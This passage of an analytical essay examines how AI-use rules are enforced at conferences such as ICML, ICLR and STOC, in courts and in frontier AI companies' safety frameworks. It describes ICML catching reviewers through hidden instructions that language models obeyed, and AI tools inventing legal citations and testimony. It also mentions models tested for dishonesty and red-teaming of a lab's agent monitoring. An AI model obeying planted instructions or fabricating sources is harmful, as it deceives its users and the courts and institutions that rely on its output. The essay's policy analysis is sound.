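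The figure of 1 percent understates how often reviewers broke the ban, because it includes all the reviews written under the permissive rule. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to estimate the rate among reviews the ban covered. Of the 23,918 main-track papers, 7,041 (29 percent) had authors who insisted on the strict rule, so at least about that share of reviews fell under it. Of the 17,310 main-track reviewers, 5,711 preferred the permissive rule, which leaves at most 67 percent under the strict one. If papers had similar numbers of reviews and reviewers had similar workloads, then between 1.5 and 3.4 percent of the reviews under the ban carried the traces. Between 4 and 10 percent of the reviewers bound by the ban had written at least one such review.

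Many more reviewers broke the rule than the organisers caught. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the strict rule admitted using a language model. That would mean the organisers caught between a fifth and a little under half of the offenders. The survey had only 1,486 respondents, including some area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer. A commercial detector, Pangram, classified only 52 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written. It may have misjudged some honest reviews, and the ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, so the true rate of violations is probably well below 48 percent.

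With the invented figures of ten hours and a hundred, a 20 to 44 percent chance of being caught should have deterred everyone with a paper at stake. Reviewers may have broken the rules because they assumed nobody would check, as conferences had rarely punished anyone for using AI in reviews. The chance of being caught also varied with the kind of use. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time, so a reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's review was very likely to be caught. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided ran almost no risk. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers who broke the rules often cited their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

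Reviewers who committed the same breach also faced different penalties. Of the 506, 108 had no active paper that depended on their reviewing, so the organisers could only delete their reviews and remove them from the pool. Comparing how often reviewers with and without such a paper broke the ban would show whether the threat to papers made any difference.

The rejection of 497 papers makes the threat of punishment more credible to next year's reviewers, so casual offenders will think they are more likely to be caught. But the publicity has also shown reviewers how the detection method works, which makes it easier for anyone determined to cheat to avoid it.

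The permissive rule was even harder to enforce. Of the reviewers working under it, 36.5 percent reported at least one use that it prohibited, such as asking a model for a paper's weaknesses. The organisers had foreseen that once reviewers may polish their text with AI, evidence of AI use in the text no longer indicates a breach. They also conceded that they could not realistically enforce some clauses, including the requirement to use only tools with adequate privacy protection.

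ICML randomly assigned some of its papers and reviewers to the two rules, so Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of the rule. Acceptance rates were nearly the same, at 27.0 and 26.5 percent, as were scores and reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if everyone obeyed. It does suggest that a ban enforced about as well as ICML's does not change which papers get in. The best remaining argument for a ban is that authors are entitled to refuse to have a chatbot read their unpublished work.

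### Reviews and references at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the results. In late 2025, Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reported a detection company's estimate that 21 percent of the conference's reviews were entirely AI-written. That would be about 16,000 of the 76,139 reviews, twenty times as many as ICML later caught.

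ICLR treated AI-generated reviews as a quality problem and did not try to punish the AI use itself. It ran two detectors over every review and told area chairs when both classified a review as wholly AI-generated. The area chairs weighed this as one sign of low quality, much as they would an unusually short review. ICLR (2026) explained that detectors are far from perfect, and that it did not want to penalise someone who had used a model to improve the writing of a sound assessment. In November, ICLR had warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews could lose their own papers. The retrospective mentions a milder penalty of not inviting back reviewers whom area chairs flag repeatedly.

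ICLR was much stricter about papers, because it could prove that many submissions cited works that do not exist. An automated system extracted the references and looked them up, but it produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then programme chairs checked the flagged references, so at least three people looked at each paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions, about 4 percent, without a decision on their merits. That total covers every kind of violation, not only invented references.

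The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) applied the same test while preparing its 2026 proceedings, when it found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works and rejected them all. ACL treated the breach the same way whether a person or a language model had invented the reference, so it did not have to prove that anyone had used AI. Checking a bibliography takes perhaps an hour, and an author who skips the check risks having a paper rejected after it has passed peer review.

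Both conferences gave up on punishing undisclosed AI use itself and instead punished one harm it causes. An author who had a chatbot write the whole paper, disclosed nothing and checked every reference would probably have gone unpunished.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have dealt with invented references for longer than conferences have. It is easy to check whether a cited case exists, and opposing lawyers have good reason to do so. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and at first stood by them when challenged. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The programmer Willison (2025) recalled expecting the story to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

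Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI tool invented. It excludes mere allegations, apart from a few decisions he includes at his discretion. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company that consulted the page two days later. Earlier counts come from Willison, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the database itself.

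| Date | Cases worldwide | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

It is tempting to conclude that the penalties have failed. But a running total can only go up, and the number of recorded cases depends on much more than how lawyers respond to fines:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation left in × share that someone notices and a court writes about

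Penalties are meant to reduce the second factor, but the other two have grown. In a survey by the State Bar of Texas, the share of lawyers who used AI rose from 30 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, and software can now check citations automatically. If use doubled and the chance of detection tripled, the count would rise sixfold with no change in lawyers' care. If carelessness also fell by a third, the count would still rise fourfold.

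Wider use of AI does not by itself explain the growth in decisions. According to Bloomberg Government, about 90 percent of the 712 decisions came in 2025. That is roughly 640, about nine times the total for all earlier years, while the share of Texas lawyers using AI only doubled over two years. Better detection, heavier use by each lawyer, or greater carelessness may account for the rest.

Since the end of 2025 the database has grown by a steady five cases a day. If AI use has kept rising, there may now be fewer recorded cases per user, as we would expect if the penalties were working. The rate could also be steady because one person has limited time to record cases. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up was "starting to feel a bit too much." UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the recorded cases are only those in which someone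 got caught and a court reported it. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year would give a better measure. This is more feasible for courts than for journals, which would have to detect chatbot use rather than look up citations.

Many of the people in the database are also not subject to professional discipline, because they have no licence to lose. UNC Law Library puts the share of American cases involving people without a lawyer at about 60 percent. Many of these people use a free chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer.

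### Fines, fees and lawyers who did not know

Some penalties have become severe. An American judge wrote in April 2025 that sanctions tended to run from $1,500 to $5,000, but in December a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500. The largest sums go to the opposing side. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who owed nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use, after the judge had already decided the case against his side. Such awards raise both factors on the left of the deterrence condition, because they increase the penalty for a breach and give opponents a financial reason to look for one.

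Most penalties are much lighter. Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions from 4 to 17 November 2025, 19 of which involve lawyers' filings. Only three of the 19 ended with an order to pay money. In three others the court gave a warning or a reprimand, in three it ordered the lawyer to explain, and in five the database records no consequence. The remaining five brought other consequences, such as a public censure or a referral to the profession's regulator. Even so, the lawyer's name usually appears in a public judgment, which may harm the lawyer more than a fine would.

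The deterrence condition fits these lawyers badly, because few of them meant to cite a fake case. They were deciding whether to check. Suppose checking takes an hour worth $300 and the fine is $5,000. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above 6 percent. The lawyer has to estimate that chance by multiplying the chance that the tool invented a case by the chance that someone notices. A lawyer who believes the tool never invents cases will put it at zero, so even a very large fine won't make checking seem worthwhile.

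Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found this kind of ignorance in many of the 114 cases involving American lawyers that she took from Charlotin's database. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms often lack the staff to double-check filings. Large firms may also be better at avoiding court when something goes wrong, and Pfefferkorn did not adjust for how many court cases firms of each size handle. Dozens of the cases came after the American Bar Association's ethics opinion of July 2024, so formal guidance had evidently not reached everyone. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days, though some of those filings may predate the first reprimand.

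Pfefferkorn suggests that every court might have to make lawyers declare that they understand the tools' fallibility. Florida's supreme court went further in May 2026 and amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the legal authorities they cite exist. A declaration takes little effort and prevents lawyers from pleading ignorance, but it does not make anyone check. In one Indiana case in Charlotin's list, the plaintiff got permission to file an index verifying the case law, and the index contained more invented citations.

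Courts can also miss fabrications that are harder to look up than a case name. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT had invented police testimony. Someone has to compare the brief with the trial record to catch invented testimony.

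### STOC 2027 and the recorded talk

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now worry about how easily AI can produce papers rather than about AI use itself. The committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and could not answer basic questions about them at the conference. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

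STOC allows authors, reviewers and committee members to use language models. Its call for papers requires authors to disclose substantive use but not copy-editing. The other rules apply regardless of AI use. Nobody may put their name on more than five submissions, all authors must be human and named, and every paper must be public. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

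Unlike a penalty, the video demands work from authors before anyone has judged the paper. An author who understands the paper can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who does not has to learn the material first, so the requirement is more work for the people the committee wants to keep out. Economists call this screening, and the organisers can do it without using a detector or accusing anyone.

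One weakness of a recorded talk is that nobody asks the authors questions, although the committee's complaint was that authors could not answer them. AI tools may also help with the slides and the organisation of the talk, so a confident speaker could present an explanation that a model had prepared. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, though they could. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, and watching 20 minutes of each would take 555 hours, or less than six hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

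Submissions doubled despite the limit of five papers and exceeded the top of the committee's expected range, though there might have been many more without the rules. ICLR has taken a similar approach for 2027, limiting each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, and its committee describes the rules as experiments.

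NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, chose nearly the opposite for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a viewpoint. People must write the text substantially themselves and attest that they did. NeurIPS may reject the work of anyone who breaks this commitment, but reviewers can check little about how a paper was written.

| Rule | What others can observe | What they can withhold | What they will probably miss |
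|---|---|---|---|
| ICML's ban for reviewers | Traces of hidden marks in a review | The reviewer's own paper | Reviewers who consult a chatbot but write the review themselves |
| ICLR and ACL on references | A cited work that does not exist | Publication | Real works that do not support the claim |
| Courts on citations | A cited case that does not exist | Money, the case, a good name | Real cases that the lawyer misdescribes, unless an opponent reads them |
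| STOC's entry rules | The number of papers per author and a recorded talk | A place in the programme | Authors who have rehearsed an explanation they do not understand |

Only ICML tried to detect AI use itself, with a trick that will work less well each year. The others check something that will remain observable however good the models become. STOC's check is the least direct, because a good talk is evidence of understanding rather than of a correct proof.

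### Who pays for enforcement

Detecting AI use by writing style would have put many honest reviewers at risk of false accusation. The detector that the cancer journals used wrongly flagged 0.22 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 50 to 120 honest reviewers' texts at ICML, depending on how many reviews fell under the ban. Kim and colleagues cite a test by Saha and colleagues of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified people's own reviews as AI-written if a model had only polished them. ICML's hidden marks and ICLR's three human checks largely avoid this problem, but the marks miss most offenders and the checks take a great deal of volunteers' time.

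AI misuse and the rules against it also burden honest people in other ways. About 40 percent of the reviewers in ICML's earlier surveys thought a ban on AI writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. Lawyers who always checked their citations now have to certify it. Authors who submit to STOC give up anonymity, which can protect unknown researchers from reviewers who favour famous names, and a nervous speaker may have a good paper rejected because of a bad talk. The committee lets authors ask for exceptions. Checking for false citations leaves judges less time for other cases. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of Texas, whose court has one of the country's busiest dockets, complained of "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

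The penalties also affect people who did nothing wrong. ICML had 76,159 authors on 24,661 papers, an average of at least three per paper. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, about a thousand of the authorships on them belonged to people who had not written the offending reviews. A doctoral student could have their main result of the year rejected because a co-author broke the rules when reviewing someone else's paper.

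ICML went further for other abuses, including mass submission of low-quality AI-generated papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned that the conference might reject every paper by any author of an offending one, even if that author didn't know about the abuse. They hoped this would make the heads of research groups more vigilant. The reasoning is sound for a group leader, who can check a student's work and is far more likely than the organisers to notice a problem, but much weaker for a student, who usually has no say over what a senior co-author does. The same objection applies when a judge ends a case because of a lawyer's fake citations, since the client loses the case.

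## What frontier AI developers promised and what they kept

Frontier AI developers mostly police themselves, unlike lawyers and conference reviewers, who answer to someone else when they break an AI rule. The developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, and researchers have since compared several of those promises with what the companies did.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies agreed to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report security flaws,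 develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, publish their models' abilities and limits, study social risks, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

In July the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model. Under either version, a company could sign and keep selling its existing models as before.

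Companies then began writing their own safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised to publish a framework at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that December, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one a year and a half after the summit. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

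METR's count of twelve companies remains the latest full one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives twelve, but it counts companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. A count made today would no longer measure only voluntary publication, because California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

Chinese companies made separate promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to maintain frameworks with thresholds.

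### What the frameworks share

Under a typical framework, the company describes a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and then tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having that capability, the company strengthens its protections against theft of the weights and misuse by customers. If the company cannot protect the model well enough, it withholds the model or stops developing it.

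The tests are only useful if they bring out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may seem harmless until someone finds a prompt that gets around the refusal. Testers can avoid underestimating a model by first training the refusals away, or by giving it tools such as web search. METR calls this capability elicitation, and fewer frameworks mention it than any other element.

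The measure of agreement used above for journals also works here. With only two positions, present and absent, its minimum is 0.5.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 | 1.00 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | 1.00 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 1.00 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 0.85 |
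| Capability thresholds | 9 | 0.63 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 0.63 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 0.63 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 0.56 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | 0.51 |

Like the journals, the companies agree most on clauses that place little burden on them. Every company reserves the right to change its framework, but a third of them state no condition under which they would stop development.

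METR's counts make the frameworks look more alike than they are. METR counts nine frameworks with a condition for halting deployment. Amazon states that it will not deploy a model above its threshold until it has adequate safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. METR also counts NVIDIA as having a condition for halting development because the company mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but NVIDIA does not say when that would be.

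The thresholds also differ in precision. Most companies describe theirs in words, but xAI sets numerical limits. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures them to lie. Outsiders with the same tests could check these limits, which is rare among the frameworks, but the honesty limit still allows a model to lie in nearly half of its answers.

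Companies also watch for different dangers. Nearly all companies with thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind adds large-scale manipulation and models that might undermine human control, while Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

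### Which pressure made them alike

Governments are part of the reason these frameworks spread. Only three companies had one when the companies gathered in Seoul, and nineteen months later METR counted twelve. When the Biden administration announced its 2023 commitments, it promised "decisive action" to keep Americans safe, which a company could read as a warning that regulation would follow. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure, though it was mild, since nobody punished the signatories that published nothing.

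Governments did not supply the frameworks' contents, however. Anthropic had written its framework before any summit asked for one. According to a CNN story carried by KQ2, the company hoped its principles would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, in what it called a "race to the top".

The wording contains some evidence of borrowing. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Magic, a much smaller company that builds coding models, refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". As with the misprint in Mississippi's ethics opinion, the match is strong evidence of a link, but it does not show who copied whom, and both companies may have taken the phrase from the same adviser.

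METR is an obvious candidate for that role. It proposed the format, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Researchers also move often between the leading developers, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DiMaggio and Powell expected a profession to spread its norms through these channels, but the companies have not published who drafted which clause.

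Most likely, professional ties explain why the first frameworks had the same parts, imitation helped smaller developers write theirs, and the Seoul promise explains why so many companies published one at all.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each company and indicator, they searched documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

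The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on AI safety, scored highest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average of 17 percent corresponds to about 8 of 48 possible points, and eleven companies scored nothing. These scores are a poor measure of actual security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged them to disclose anything. Wang and colleagues add that the commitment on model weights makes little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models.

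The method can also give companies too much credit. One indicator is whether a company takes steps to protect children, and another is whether it advances privacy. Almost any large technology company can point to documents on both. Wang and colleagues blame the vague wording of the commitments and recommend that future ones specify what counts as fulfilment.

More fundamentally, the scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models for dangerous uses before they signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and would probably have continued without them. To measure the effect, a researcher would need the same scores from before the commitments, or from similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of data in their study of the chemical industry.

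### Grades for frameworks and conduct

In December 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI scored the texts of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, assesses what companies do as well as what they write. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. The grades follow the American school scale, from A (best) to F (fail). The institute published the overall scores and a separate grade for safety frameworks.

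| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

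The four companies that ignored the survey took the last four places, but the grades do not show whether they were the least careful or only told the reviewers least. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. Axios also pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades, but the finding that some companies have no framework would be hard to dispute.

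The reviewers' most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. This is easiest to check for Anthropic, because it keeps every version of its policy online.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR's comparison quotes, contained one of the firmest promises in the industry. Anthropic would withdraw a model from customers or delete its weights if the model needed the stronger safeguards called ASL-3 and the company could not provide them or an equivalent. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

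In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in following the earlier rules during the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. Few companies disclose such lapses voluntarily, and these were small. But Anthropic was assessing its own compliance, and it responded partly by relaxing the rule, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

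The promise to pause was never publicly tested. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore divided the policy into steps it expects to take whatever its rivals do, such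 as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still promises a delay for what it calls highly capable models, but the promise depends on its competitors. These models could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
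|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
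| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but it follows from the other three, and the company had said it expected it. The promise to delay thus applies when Anthropic is far ahead or everybody is careful, and lapses when the race is close and somebody is not careful. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

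In exchange, the new policy lets outsiders see more. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. If it defends a decision by arguing that competitors' models already pose much of the risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission, must approve the report. When a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must commission a review by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

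In 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, published reviews of two of Anthropic's risk analyses. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This outside scrutiny is closer to INPO's inspections of nuclear plants than to a chemical company's self-assessment. But METR can only publish its findings, whereas INPO was backed by an insurer and a regulator.

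### The critics' answer

Many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told reporters that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping pace with the models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, which quotes him, also reported that the US defence secretary had threatened a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its safeguards. In its own announcement, Anthropic gave competition as the main reason, adding that the science of evaluating models is immature, that governments have been slow to act, and that one company could hardly meet the requirements of the higher safety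 levels alone.

Anthropic's defenders make a reasonable case. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that stopped alone might not improve safety. It is also more honest for a company to withdraw a promise it does not expect to keep than to leave it on its website, as journals do with policies that hardly anyone follows.

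Rivals were already racing in September 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause. It was a valuable promise because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it, which showed other companies and governments that such a pledge may last only until it starts to matter. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as every company was before there were any frameworks.

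The disagreement depends largely on what competitors would do if a leading developer paused. Anthropic's argument is strong if they would carry on unchanged, but if a pause would alarm governments and embarrass rivals into slowing down, the old promise was worth keeping even with serious drawbacks. No frontier developer has publicly tried pausing, so neither side has much evidence.

The criticism grew on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a challenge to the company's branding. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the center, report in *Anthropic Accused of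 Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that the center led the effort and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but "quietly" is less accurate, since it announced version 3.0 in a public post on the day it took effect. "Quietly" better describes the May 2025 change to the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote.

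The signatories do not all want the same thing. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) names among them Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants faster AI development. Others, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think building superintelligence would be a catastrophe. They can agree that Anthropic's reputation is better than its conduct even if they disagree about how it should act. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, so the statement and the index are not entirely independent judgements. The index still ranked Anthropic first, which is compatible with the statement if the whole field is unsafe.

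### Rivals as a reason to loosen safeguards

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its safeguards depend on competitors. The second version of its framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

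Google DeepMind's clause on theft, in the version METR quotes, lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to models of similar capability. If several companies used this test, none would have to strengthen its security before the others did, and all could pass with the same low level of security.

Other frameworks have a similar effect because of how they define their thresholds. Meta will stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Once a competitor's model enables the same scenario, Meta's is no longer unique. Amazon measures how much a model helps beyond publicly available research and tools, which will include more powerful AI models every year. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline doesn't change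 when rivals release something dangerous.

There is a sound argument for judging a new model's risk by how much it adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a toxin, withholding a second one protects nobody. But each release raises the baseline for the next. If five companies in turn release a model that helps an attacker 10 percent more than whatever is already available, the attacker ends up with 1.1^5 = 1.61 times the original help, even though no company has exceeded its limit.

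### What the law now copies

Governments have meanwhile put much of what the companies wrote into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. New York's act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

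The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is soft law backed by the AI Act. Companies may choose not to sign, but according to Zhang and colleagues, those with the riskiest models must then satisfy the Act in some other way. The Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine such companies to begin in August 2026.

| Practice | Company frameworks with it, out of 12 | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
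|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | The company must describe how it sets and assesses them | The company must set measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached |
| Safeguards | 12 | The company must describe how it applies them after its assessments | They must withstand attempts to get around them |
| Halting deployment | 9 | The company must explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy | Only models with acceptable risk may go on the market |
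| Halting development | 8 | No equivalent | The same test of acceptable risk applies |
| Reporting incidents | Not among METR's elements | Within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within two days for the worst damage to infrastructure |

California's SB 53 copied the form of the companies' frameworks more than their strictest content. A developer must have thresholds and explain them, but it chooses where to set them. A company breaches the law if it ignores its current framework, but the law does much less to stop it from replacing that framework with a weaker one. Fifty-four days after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so some promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy may remain purely voluntary.

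The EU code is stricter because signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, although a regulator can now ask it to justify that decision.

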